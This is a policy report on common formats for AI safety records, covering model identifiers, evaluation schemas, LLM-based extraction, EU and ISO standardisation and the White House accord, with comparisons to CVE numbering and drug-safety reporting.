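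Sending a record through a central format takes two conversions. If each conversion keeps 80% of cases correct, and the errors are independent and never cancel, 64% of cases (0.8 × 0.8) remain correct. If both conversions fail on the same 20% of cases, 80% remain correct, and if they fail on entirely different cases, only 60% do. Errors can also cancel. Converting A's labels to B's and back turns the fictional scenes that became "Real violence" back into "Violence", so 80 cases are correct and only the 20 conversations about legal advice end up with the wrong label.

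A central format therefore requires 868 fewer converters in the example of 31 formats, but records are converted twice and can lose information each time. Two organisations that exchange many records may still want a direct converter. They can also store the original label next to the converted one, as Reuel and colleagues do with the names of models and benchmarks, so later readers can redo the conversion.

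Some schemes have almost no useful crosswalk between them. Sidhu and colleagues note that the MIT AI Risk Repository has one taxonomy for the causes of incidents and another for the harms. Knowing that an incident injured someone does little to establish whether the cause was an accident or deliberate misuse.

Merging categories can change a study's conclusions. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to the US securities regulator. When risks were divided into 24 types, in 50% of cases the companies had disclosed the relevant type neither before the incident nor in their next regular filing. The share fell to 42% with seven broader categories, and to 26% when any disclosed AI harm counted as a match. With broad categories, a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers can count as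 disclosure of damage to the wider information ecosystem.

### One model with three names

Analysts combine records with a join, which links entries that have the same value in some field. Suppose a regulator has a test result for "gpt-4", a flaw report on "gpt-4-0613" and an incident report about "OpenAI GPT-4". Reuel and colleagues give these three names as examples of how different sources refer to one model. A join that requires exact matches will treat them as three models with one record each, so the regulator may not notice that a model with a known flaw was later involved in an incident.

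A shared identifier would let the regulator find all three records and have someone read them, even if they stayed in three formats. It also requires agreement on only one field. A shared format would not help if authors could still write any name they liked. A shared identifier may therefore be more useful than a shared format, although it doesn't make the contents comparable.

The Every Eval Ever collection spells Claude 3.5 Sonnet two ways, with and without hyphens. The two spellings have 610 and 604 results, so a search for either one misses about half of the model's results. Incident databases have the same problem with events. Allmendinger and colleagues had to group records from three databases by event to get a list of 9,001 incidents.

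Software can repair some of these names. Reuel and colleagues' program ignores capital letters and punctuation, looks up known aliases and removes a few common suffixes. In a sample of names, it was right for 98.3% of models, 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of measures. A score is filed correctly only if all three are right, which happens in about 66% of cases (0.983 × 0.774 × 0.867) if the errors are independent. This estimate is rough because a few popular names account for many of the results. The team developed its matching rules on the same collection, so the program may do worse on new data.

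A good identifier has to separate the model from its version. "gpt-4-0613" refers to a version from June 2023, while "gpt-4" does not specify one. If a database merges the two, it may attribute a flaw to a version that never had it, but if it keeps them apart, it can't link their records. Reuel and colleagues avoid both problems by splitting "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" into a model, GPT-4o, and a version, the date.

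Shared identifiers only work if the developer gives each version its own name. Batzner and colleagues' guide for contributors lists dated names for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but undated ones, such as "gemini-2.5-pro", for Google's. If a company changes a model or its safeguards without changing the name, outsiders may not know that two records describe different systems. Developers are therefore in the best position to issue identifiers.

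### Required fields and extensions

The designers of a common format have to decide what every record must contain. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined documentation for five leading models and 100 Hugging Face model cards, and found 947 different section names, including 97 for information about how to use a model. It proposes a core of 20 to 30 fields for all high-impact models.

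Batzner and colleagues included a field in their schema if at least one existing source reported the information, most contributors considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and other sources were likely to have it in future. Many other details go into slots called `additional_details`, where contributors can add their own fields.

Four of the AI projects for Drupal, a free program for building websites, were working on ways to test AI features but had no shared format. In May 2026, Drupal developers proposed that each project keep its own format and convert its results to the Every Eval Ever schema. They wanted to put extra information in a separate block, `x_drupal`, but the schema forbids unknown fields at the top level. Drupal's *Cross-project result envelope tracking* records that they dropped the block and moved the information into the `additional_details` slots.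 A trial conversion then worked from start to finish.

The rule that blocked `x_drupal` also catches misspelled field names. In one of the Drupal projects, a test file could contain the misspelled field `expecteed_facts` without causing an error. The affected question received a low score or no score, and Drupal developers proposed a schema to catch such mistakes. If a format accepts any field anywhere, a program can't distinguish a misspelling from a deliberate addition.

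Extension slots are a compromise, because the automatic check is strict outside them but loose inside them. Two organisations can still store the same fact there under different names. Drupal's *Shared dataset registry* suggests separate extensions for different kinds of test, since a test of document search needs different fields from a test of an agent. A popular extension could then become an official field in the next version.

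### Versions and conformance tests

Formats have to change as AI systems do, but a change can make old records unreadable or alter their meaning. Batzner and colleagues do not rewrite records already in the collection. A corrected record points to the one it replaces, and every record remains valid under the version of the schema its author used. Reuel and colleagues promise to support both the old and new versions for at least 90 days after a field's meaning changes. However, each old version still in use is effectively another format for readers to support.

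A conformance test should cover software that reads records as well as software that writes them. Every Eval Ever's automatic check covers only the files that contributors submit. To test software that reads records, an examiner could give it two toxicity scores, 0.1 and 0.3, and check that it ranks 0.1 as better.

Such tests are only possible once the meaning of each field is settled. In July 2026, the *Review summary* from EvalEval, the research coalition behind the schema, listed 79 open comments and none resolved. One reviewer complained that an average over several benchmarks looks the same as a score on a single benchmark. HELM's results for GPT-4o, for example, include a "Mean score" of 0.634 alongside a score of 0.713 on MMLU-Pro. A program that averaged all the entries would count the mean as an extra test. The project also had to decide whether contributors should write "unknown"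 for every missing value, including numerical ones.

### Language models as converters

*Blueprints of Trust* (2025) notes that most system cards are PDFs or web pages and that very few have a structured schema. Language models can read these documents and fill in a schema's fields at little cost. Mamirov and colleagues used them to collect and score documentation for 50 models for less than $3 in total. If the results are accurate enough, developers have less reason to adopt a common format.

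The accuracy of data extraction by language models varies widely between documents. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026), four reviewers checked information that two models had extracted from 30 car recall notices, and 98.6% of the reviewers' 720 ratings were "fully correct". *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Safety Data Extraction* (2026) tested models on ten safety data sheets, which describe the hazards of chemicals. The best setup was 84% accurate, below the 90% that the researchers required for use without human checks.

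If these figures apply to each field and errors are independent, a 20-field record would be entirely correct about 75% of the time at 98.6% accuracy per field (0.986²⁰) and about 3% of the time at 84% (0.84²⁰).

The test closest to AI safety records comes from Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*. They had a Gemini model rearrange 48 detailed model cards to fit a standard template, then compared each new card with a checklist of the facts in the original. The median card kept 93.8% of its facts, but the worst kept only 47.9%.

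The Gemini model also invented or misinterpreted content in 147 of 1,440 sections (10.2%), although the team had instructed it to add nothing and to write "Not available" where information was missing. The sections on intended users and ethical considerations had the most errors, each in 15 of the 48 cards. Many of the errors on ethics were harmless copies of the template's instructions. But the new card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat contained broad claims about safety practices that were not in the original, so a regulator who read only the new card could credit the developer with undocumented precautions. The team used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an old model by late 2026, and newer models probably make fewer such errors.

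Language models also do well at sorting incidents into categories, a task on which people often disagree. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two people's labels for responses to AI incidents had an overlap of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a language model's labels had overlaps of 0.76 and 0.81 with theirs. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small check on incidents involving self-driving cars and chatbots. In Allmendinger and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5.5 and a human coder had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.92 (1 is perfect) on 100 incidents. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, matched human labels for 87% of actions and 79% of the parties involved, but the tasks and measures are too different to show how much models have improved.

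Crosswalks between policies seem harder. In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), language models rated how closely pairs of policy documents matched on various topics. Their ratings differed from human ratings by one to two points on average on a five-point scale, and the study recommends using the models only for drafts that people then review.

Neither a schema nor a perfect reader can recover information that nobody wrote down. If the laboratory that tested the fictional Tern-7B publishes the score without the sampling temperature, a language model reading the report could guess 0, a common setting, and might often be right. But it would be wrong about tests run at unusual temperatures, where readers most need the information, and the record would still look complete.

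Extraction also requires someone to define the fields. Allmendinger and colleagues gave their models a written codebook with the 24 types of risk. Language models make it less important for authors to write in a common format, but recipients still need common fields to extract into. Developers could extract the data themselves, correct the mistakes and publish the result with the PDF. Otherwise, each recipient might produce a slightly different record from the same document.

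### Objections to an early standard

A format chosen too early can lock in its designers' assumptions. Every Eval Ever works best for text-based tests of a single model, and one reviewer has asked how to record systems that pass requests between several models. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their schema reflects research that mostly concerns English and the leading models, and that it could crowd out other approaches. They let anyone propose changes or competing definitions, but concede that this only partly solves the problem because people tend to use whatever is already established.

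Mamirov and colleagues oppose an immediate global standard for documentation. They argue that AI changes faster than governments can agree, and that the result could be a weak standard containing only what everyone already accepts. Their small core of fields would build on existing model cards and leave room for additions. If an early choice turned out to be poor, developers would have to replace only a few fields. Waiting also has a drawback, because it lets more records and software accumulate in incompatible formats.

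Another objection is that a common format makes unlike things look comparable. For example, LLaMA 65B's two conflicting MMLU scores could appear in the same column of a table. Batzner and colleagues respond that their schema stores the harness with each score. Reuel and colleagues similarly keep HELM's label "COT correct", for answers that follow written reasoning, separate from ordinary accuracy. A ranking that shows only scores would still mislead, because readers wouldn't see these labels.

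Companies may also treat a standard as a box-ticking exercise. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on companies' disclosures of cybersecurity risks, which were once associated with later breaches and were therefore useful to investors. The association weakened after the US securities regulator issued guidance in 2011 that led companies to disclose such risks regardless of their actual exposure. Because the guidance concerned what to disclose, the weaker association is better evidence against requiring vague warnings than against common formats. Companies would find it harder to use boilerplate in a field for the number of test questions than in a field for whether a risk exists.

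Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a complete record as proof of a good test, and they deliberately award no grades or pass marks. Keeping most fields optional reduces the pressure to write filler but also makes it easier for developers to leave out embarrassing details.

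## Standards bodies and how a common format becomes a standard

Anyone can publish a format. Every Eval Ever came from a research coalition, and CycloneDX came from a software security foundation. A format becomes a standard when a recognised standards body approves it under its voting rules. Regulators are more comfortable citing a standard in law than one research group's file format, and companies know it will not change without notice. But approval usually takes years, and the best-known AI standards describe how an organisation should manage its work rather than what its records should contain.

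### From proposal to use

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards together in a committee called JTC 1/SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, such as Britain's BSI. The table shows how a hypothetical format for AI incident reports would move through the committee and into use.

| Stage | What happens | Time |
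|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body submits an outline; members vote on whether to start, and several must promise experts | About 3 months |
| Drafting | Experts agree on fields and definitions, and the committee comments on drafts | Often a year or more |
| Enquiry | All national members vote on the draft and send comments | 12 weeks |
| Final vote | Members accept or reject the final text; ISO skips this vote if the enquiry led to no technical changes | 8 weeks |
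| Publication | ISO and IEC publish the standard | A few weeks |
| Conformance testing | Someone writes test files and checks products with them | No set time |
| Use | Companies build the format into their software, and customers or regulators ask for it | No set time |

ISO usually estimates that the first five stages take three years. A draft passes the enquiry if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The second condition can be stricter. If the only voters are 30 participating members, 20 votes in favour meet the first condition, but the draft needs at least 23 to meet the second.

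An existing format can become a standard faster because JTC 1 lets approved outside organisations submit a finished specification directly to the enquiry vote. SPDX, a format for listing software components, was first released in 2011, and version 2.2.1 became ISO/IEC 5962 this way in 2021. That standard has no dedicated field for a model's limitations, because SPDX added its AI profile only in version 3.0, in 2024. CycloneDX was faster. It added its model card section in 2023, and Ecma International, a smaller standards body, approved it as a standard in 2024.

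Publishing a standard does not guarantee that products using it will work together. ISO does not test products itself, so the body that wrote the format, or someone else, has to build the tests. C2PA published the first version of its specification in January 2022 and started its conformance programme in 2025. Five years or more from proposal to tested products is therefore a reasonable guess for a format that starts from nothing.

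### Management standards and data formats

Management standards set requirements for an organisation, such as assessing risks, training staff and keeping logs, while data formats specify what a record must contain. Other standards set out how to run a test.

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides the field into five layers: laws, standards, assessment procedures, assessment tools and certification. In its example, a law requires AI systems to be fair, a standard defines what fairness involves, a procedure sets out how to assess it, a tool carries out the assessment, and a certifier confirms the result. None of the layers specifically covers the format of the resulting record, so two certifiers could follow all five and still write reports that no program can combine.

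ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main management standard for AI. An organisation that wants a certificate sets objectives, assesses its AI risks, chooses controls to deal with them, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An annex lists 38 possible controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it explains why. An outside auditor then checks that the organisation has a working management system.

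Several of the controls concern safety records:

- The organisation must decide when its AI systems keep event logs, which has to include at least the time when they are in use.
- It must have a documented plan for telling users about incidents.
- It must give outsiders a way to report harmful effects.

None of these controls sets field names, units or allowed values. Suppose two certified companies each have a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose of medicine to a user. The first company's plan is to email affected customers a paragraph of text, and the second's is to post the event on a status page under "degraded output quality". An auditor could approve both plans, because each company wrote one and followed it. Someone who wanted to count such incidents across the two companies would have to read the email and the status page and work out what happened.

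Anthropic and Google Cloud both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but Anthropic reports a filter's refusal with status code 200, while Google uses status code 400. The two companies also define their biological risk thresholds differently. The standard was never meant to align such details, so a regulator cannot treat a certificate as evidence that a company's records will be usable elsewhere.

The certificate may still help indirectly. If an auditor makes a company keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, more records pass the production step and are available to convert.

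Testing standards come closer to interoperability. Agarwal and Nene list ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring how well a system classifies things, and ISO/IEC 24029-2, on assessing the robustness of neural networks. If two laboratories follow the same method, their scores are more likely to be comparable. They can still store the scores in incompatible files, but that is easier to fix than a difference in method.

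### The bodies and their powers

| Body | Who decides | What it has issued for AI | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | National standards bodies, one vote each | ISO/IEC 42001, terminology, risk guidance, test methods | No, unless a law or contract requires it |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 (Europe) | National bodies of 34 countries; formal votes take population into account | EN 18286 on quality management; others in development | No, but it can give a legal advantage under the AI Act |
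| NIST (United States) | The agency itself, after public comment | AI Risk Management Framework; "zero drafts" | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | The agency itself | Tests of models, guidance on testing | No |
| Industry consortia | Member companies, under each group's own rules | C2PA manifests, AILuminate, Croissant | No, unless a law or contract requires it |
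| Network of national AI safety institutes | Government institutes, by agreement | Joint tests and shared principles | No |

None of the bodies in the table can order a developer to use a format. A standard becomes compulsory only when a government, a customer or an industry group requires it.

NIST began its zero drafts in 2025 to try to shorten the drafting stage. NIST publishes an outline, collects comments from anyone, and writes a full draft, which it then gives to a standards body that can change or reject it. The first subjects included testing and documentation for models and datasets. The approach lets people without a seat on a committee influence the text early, when it is easiest to change, but it does not shorten the later votes.

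The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the US government created in June 2025 by renaming the US AI Safety Institute, mostly tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It does not approve standards, but it could still influence record formats, because a developer that wants CAISI to test its model has a reason to supply records the agency can use.

The international network of safety institutes started in November 2024 with ten members, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could change the results. The LLaMA 65B problem had recurred even among government laboratories that were trying to cooperate. The institutes are well placed to agree on how to record a test, since they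 run many tests and do not compete for customers, but they have no procedure for turning such an agreement into a standard.

Consortia usually move faster than formal bodies because they have fewer members to persuade. They also have narrower interests. A company outside the group may have to implement a format it did not help design.

Formal bodies have a milder version of this problem. National bodies cast the votes, but the experts who write the text are volunteers whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies. The European Commission has proposed changes to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more of a say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These aims may conflict, because more participants mean more comments to resolve. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the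 Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are developed, according to the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Harmonised standards in the EU

The European Union has the strongest means of getting companies to follow a voluntary standard. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

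The Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, Europe's two main standards bodies. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the text or adapts an international standard, and the national standards bodies vote on it. The Commission then checks that the result meets the law's requirements. The presumption of conformity starts only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

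The AI Act requires the maker of software that screens job applicants to have a quality management system. If there is a harmonised standard for such systems, the company can show that it followed the standard, and an authority that disagrees has to explain what is wrong. Otherwise, the company has to work out what the requirement means and persuade the authorities that its system is good enough. Companies can still comply in some other way when a standard exists, but few are likely to take that risk, so a format inside a harmonised standard would probably spread quickly.

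No common format for AI safety records exists yet. The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026 and reports that the Commission announced its reference in the Official Journal on October 19.

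EN 18286 took 41 months from the request. It is a management standard, so it has the same limitation as ISO/IEC 42001. It can require a company to have a procedure for reporting serious incidents, for instance, without making two companies' reports alike. The presumption of conformity is therefore narrow, and a company that follows EN 18286 still has to show separately that its technical documentation and event logs comply with the law. One of the unfinished European standards, on logging by AI systems, could do more than EN 18286 to help developers exchange records.

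The missing standards are also one reason the Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's note. The delay is 16 months for uses such as recruitment and a year for AI in regulated products. The Commission had originally proposed that the rules start once standards were available, or on a final date at the latest. The adopted law sets fixed dates, so the rules will begin even if the committee is late again. Companies would then have to comply without most of the presumptions they were promised.

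Work on standards for the leading general-purpose models has not started. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any, the European Parliament reports. The Commission instead points developers to the code of practice, which includes the Model Documentation Form. It presents the code as a practical tool comparable to a harmonised standard, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

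If the Commission made a request in December 2026 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the first standard would appear in May 2030. Developers will have released many more generations of models by then. The delay matters less for fields that are unlikely to change, such as a model's identifier or the date of a test, than for a list of dangerous abilities. A request limited to the stable fields could also be finished sooner, although JTC 21's record so far gives little reason to expect this.

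### The White House accord

The United States has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

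1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from all of these people.

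The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, but its text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

The September document had no dates. On December 3, the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on some. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The companies are also to announce by then how they will put technical controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor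 model safety’*, points out that the outside auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Neither the accord's four layers nor its December dates specify a common report. The third layer calls for "independent assessments" of whether the controls are "operating as intended", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), but it doesn't list the controls to examine or set a scale for the findings. The reports go to each company's own board, so another developer or a regulator may never receive them. The word "internal" in "minimum internal standards" also suggests that each company will write its own.

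Suppose one company's auditor examines ten biosecurity controls and finds that eight work. Another company's auditor checks only whether the monitoring software is switched on, and finds that it is. Both companies have kept their commitment, and if they published the results as percentages, the second would look better, with 100% to the first's 80%.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a related criticism. The accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two assessments could differ greatly in rigour. Customers could also mistake a favourable but narrow report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants reports to state their scope, limits and main findings clearly. These gaps are real, although Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements.

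Existing audit practice could supply part of a common report. Desai describes a new service that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. SOC 2 reports follow a common outline that includes the auditor's opinion, a description of the system and, in the fuller version, the tests performed and their results. If the six companies asked their auditors to use such an outline, readers could find the scope of each audit in the same place, but they would need an agreed list of controls to compare the findings.

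The accord commits the companies to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they have a forum for this. Six companies could agree on a report template in months, but they would be choosing the form of their own audits and might leave out anything that would embarrass all of them.

### Is interoperability neglected?

People who argue for more work on a problem often call it neglected. One way to test that claim for AI safety records is to check whether each kind of record has a written specification, a conformance test and any legal requirements.

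| Kind of record | Specification | Conformance test | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | Many, including SPDX and CycloneDX | Automatic file checks with few required fields | EU requires documentation, in no particular file format |
| Evaluation results | Every Eval Ever; STREAM for biological and chemical tests | Automatic check of submitted files | EU requires tests of the most capable models, but no common format for results |
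| Flaw reports | FLARE-AI | None known | No general duty specific to AI |
| Incident reports | The OECD's 29 criteria; separate government forms | None known | EU and California; New York from January 2027 |
| Provenance metadata | C2PA, IPTC | C2PA's conformance programme | EU and, in part, California |
| Watermarks | No common way to read them | None for reading across companies | EU, as far as technically feasible |
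| Harm labels | AILuminate's 12 hazards, among others | None for how companies apply the labels | None known |
| Refusal signals | Open Responses, in part | None for the reasons given | None known |

Specifications are the least neglected part of standardization. Seven of the eight kinds of safety record have at least a partial specification, and model documentation has so many that another would mostly create work for the people who write converters. Several groups have already designed the kind of "standard format" that advocates call for in model cards and evaluation results.

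Conformance tests are much less common. Only provenance metadata has a full programme for testing products. The checks for documentation and evaluation results cover only files, not the software that reads them, so they miss cases where the software misinterprets a file.

The legal column shows that at least one jurisdiction requires developers to produce information for five of the eight kinds of record, but such a requirement does not necessarily make the records usable by others. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them with "standardised protocols and tools", although the Commission has not asked anyone to write standards for these models. The rules on marking AI-generated content come closest to requiring interoperability. The EU's rule mentions it explicitly, and California's refers to widely adopted specifications.

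Incident reporting has changed the most. Agarwal and Nene chose it as an example of an underdeveloped subject, one that lacked legal mandates, standard taxonomies and certification in most jurisdictions. The EU and California now have mandates in force, but the definitions still conflict and no certification scheme has followed.

An inventory of this kind lists a format with no users in the same way as one that every major platform reads. It also leaves out private arrangements, so the members of the Frontier Model Forum may have a good shared format for flaw reports that nobody outside the Forum has seen. The number of people or the amount of money devoted to each kind of record would be a better measure of neglect, but nobody appears to have counted either.

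A blank entry does not necessarily deserve attention. No law requires refusal signals, and no test checks the reasons given, but a programmer can handle the main providers' signals with a few rules for each. Flaw reports deserve attention more, because developers do not have to forward them to each other and the one public format has few confirmed recipients.

The shortage of conformance tests may be the easiest gap to close. The coalition behind Every Eval Ever, for example, could publish a few dozen sample files with the correct interpretation of each. It would have to settle what the disputed fields mean, but it could do so without waiting for a committee vote or a new law.

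## Common formats in other industries

Several industries have used common formats long enough to show their benefits and drawbacks. Software companies number security flaws and social networks share digital fingerprints of banned images, mostly by choice. Regulators require drug makers to report side effects and listed companies to file accounts in a set format.

### CVE numbers for software flaws

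In 1998, a dozen security organisations each used a different name for the same flaw in phf, a phone-book program that ran on web servers. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker) lists all the names, from "http_escshellcmd" to "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". Customers could not easily tell which flaws a security product checked for. Christey told GCN (2009), a publication for government technology staff, that one scanning tool claimed to check for 400 flaws but covered about as many distinct problems as another that claimed 200.

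*Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) pointed out that without common names, someone has to maintain a table of equivalent entries for every pair of databases. A central list avoids this, much as a central format reduces the number of converters. Mann and Christey proposed a list of flaws with no categories. Chemists similarly had a list of 33 elements in 1787, which let them communicate for more than 80 years before Mendeleev published the periodic table.

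MITRE launched the list, called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), in September 1999 with 321 entries, eight months after the paper. Each identifier combines a year and a serial number, so the phf flaw became CVE-1999-0067. The first organisation to ask gets the next identifier and can reserve it before announcing a flaw. The first public warning can therefore include the identifier, and later writers can copy it instead of inventing a name.

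Older flaws took much more work. In the summer of 2000, ten organisations gave MITRE about 8,400 records from their own databases. MITRE discarded 2,500 as duplicates or as outside its definition, and set aside 1,100 for further study. Another 3,900, or 46% of the total, lacked references or had descriptions too vague to use. The remaining 900 became 563 proposed entries in September 2001. Analysts therefore had to read each record even to produce a list of bare names.

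No general law required security companies to use CVE numbers. The CVE Program's *History* credits their early uptake to products and services sold as "CVE-compatible". It probably helped that MITRE did not sell a competing scanner and that companies did not have to change their own databases. There seems to be no good estimate of how much time CVE has saved.

MITRE later shared the job of assigning numbers with other organisations, called numbering authorities. Each has a defined area; Microsoft, for example, numbers flaws in its own products. By September 2025 there were more than 460, according to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors the programme. These authorities do not all count the same way. Epoch AI (2026) notes that the Linux project became an authority in February 2024 and then started numbering thousands of bug fixes that it had copied into older versions. A jump in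 Linux's total in 2024 is therefore poor evidence that Linux became less secure.

### The backlog and the funding scare

A CVE record can be little more than a number and a short description. NIST runs the US National Vulnerability Database, where analysts add a severity score and a list of affected products. They completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to NIST (2026). But submissions had risen 263% since 2020, and NIST never cleared a backlog that began in early 2024. NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports.

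In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every record. It now starts with flaws that meet certain criteria, and has moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can request an analysis by email. Without one, a company that finds an unanalysed record may have to work out for itself which of its products are affected. CISA has a plan to improve the records, but *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports experts' complaint that the plan does not address software identifiers. A flaw can have one number while the product that contains it has several names, just as the same model can appear in AI records as both "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

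The programme also depended on one contract. MITRE's funding from the US government was due to run out in April 2025, which would have left old entries online but stopped new flaws from being added. A contract clause extended the funding by 11 months, according to CPO Magazine, but nobody had committed money beyond March 2026. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports that many experts criticised the programme as a single point of failure.

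Some people responded by proposing private or non-profit management. CISA opposed this, arguing that private organisations have conflicts of interest, though it was also defending its own role. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write that role into US law. Meanwhile, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has taken over some of the coordination. By August 2026, it supervised 20 numbering organisations, eight of which had previously come under MITRE (Bada, 2026, *Comment l'ENISA est devenue un pivot du programme CVE en neuf mois*). Having a second coordinator makes the scheme less dependent on the US government, and users keep the same numbers.

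### More than 100,000 flaws in 2026

Numbering authorities recorded over 100,000 security flaws between January and mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) takes the figure from the security company VulnCheck, which says that researchers found most of the flaws with the help of AI. The September forecast for the whole year was 96,000. VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws on November 13, while the website CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 the next morning, according to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026). At its record pace of 2025, NIST could analyse fewer than half of these flaws.

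Software flaws are being numbered faster than they are repaired. Anthropic has used its models to search open-source software for flaws since April 2026 and keeps a public ledger of the results. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in the ledger, 217 of them marked as fixed. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in about two months.

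These figures make the repair rate look worse than it is. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, and identified this review as the bottleneck. Maintainers cannot repair flaws that nobody has reported yet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, also points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software. Still, a number does not relieve the shortage of checking and repair work.

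To cope, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, now take reports of low- and medium-severity flaws as public posts, where more people can help. They made the change on October 26 and kept the private channel for serious flaws. Attackers may also be getting faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a median of 80 days from a flaw's publication to its known exploitation, down from 120 in 2025.

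Organisations that identify flaws by the same numbers still disagree about how many have been exploited. VulnCheck lists 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026, about 1.4% of the total. Google counted 141 that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August (Greig, 2026). The shorter period explains only part of this tenfold difference, so the two companies probably also define exploitation differently. An analyst with both lists could at least compare them flaw by flaw, which was very laborious in 1998.

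### Drug-safety reports

After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, ten countries began pooling reports of suspected side effects through the World Health Organization in 1968. The pool now has tens of millions of reports. A drug's rare side effects may not appear in trials with a few thousand patients, and one country may have too few cases for anyone to notice them.

In 1997, regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on a common electronic format, E2B, for reporting suspected drug reactions. They worked through the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). An E2B report has fields for the patient, the drugs taken, the suspected reaction and the outcome. It also has a worldwide case number, because a doctor, a company and a medical journal may all describe the same patient.

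The reaction field uses terms from MedDRA, a five-level medical dictionary that ICH introduced in the late 1990s. A reporter's "heart attack" is a lowest-level term under the preferred term "myocardial infarction", which belongs to broader groups of heart disorders. Analysts can therefore count cases of one condition or of a whole group without rereading the reports. Companies pay a subscription that rises with their revenue, and regulators get the dictionary free.

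Analysts can search pooled reports for a drug with an unusually large share of reports describing one reaction. The numbers below are an invented example of six countries' pooled reports on a new drug.

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 12 | 588 | 600 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 199,000 | 200,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the reaction's share among the new drug's reports by its share among all others:

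PRR = (12 / 600) / (1,000 / 200,000) = 0.02 / 0.005 = 4

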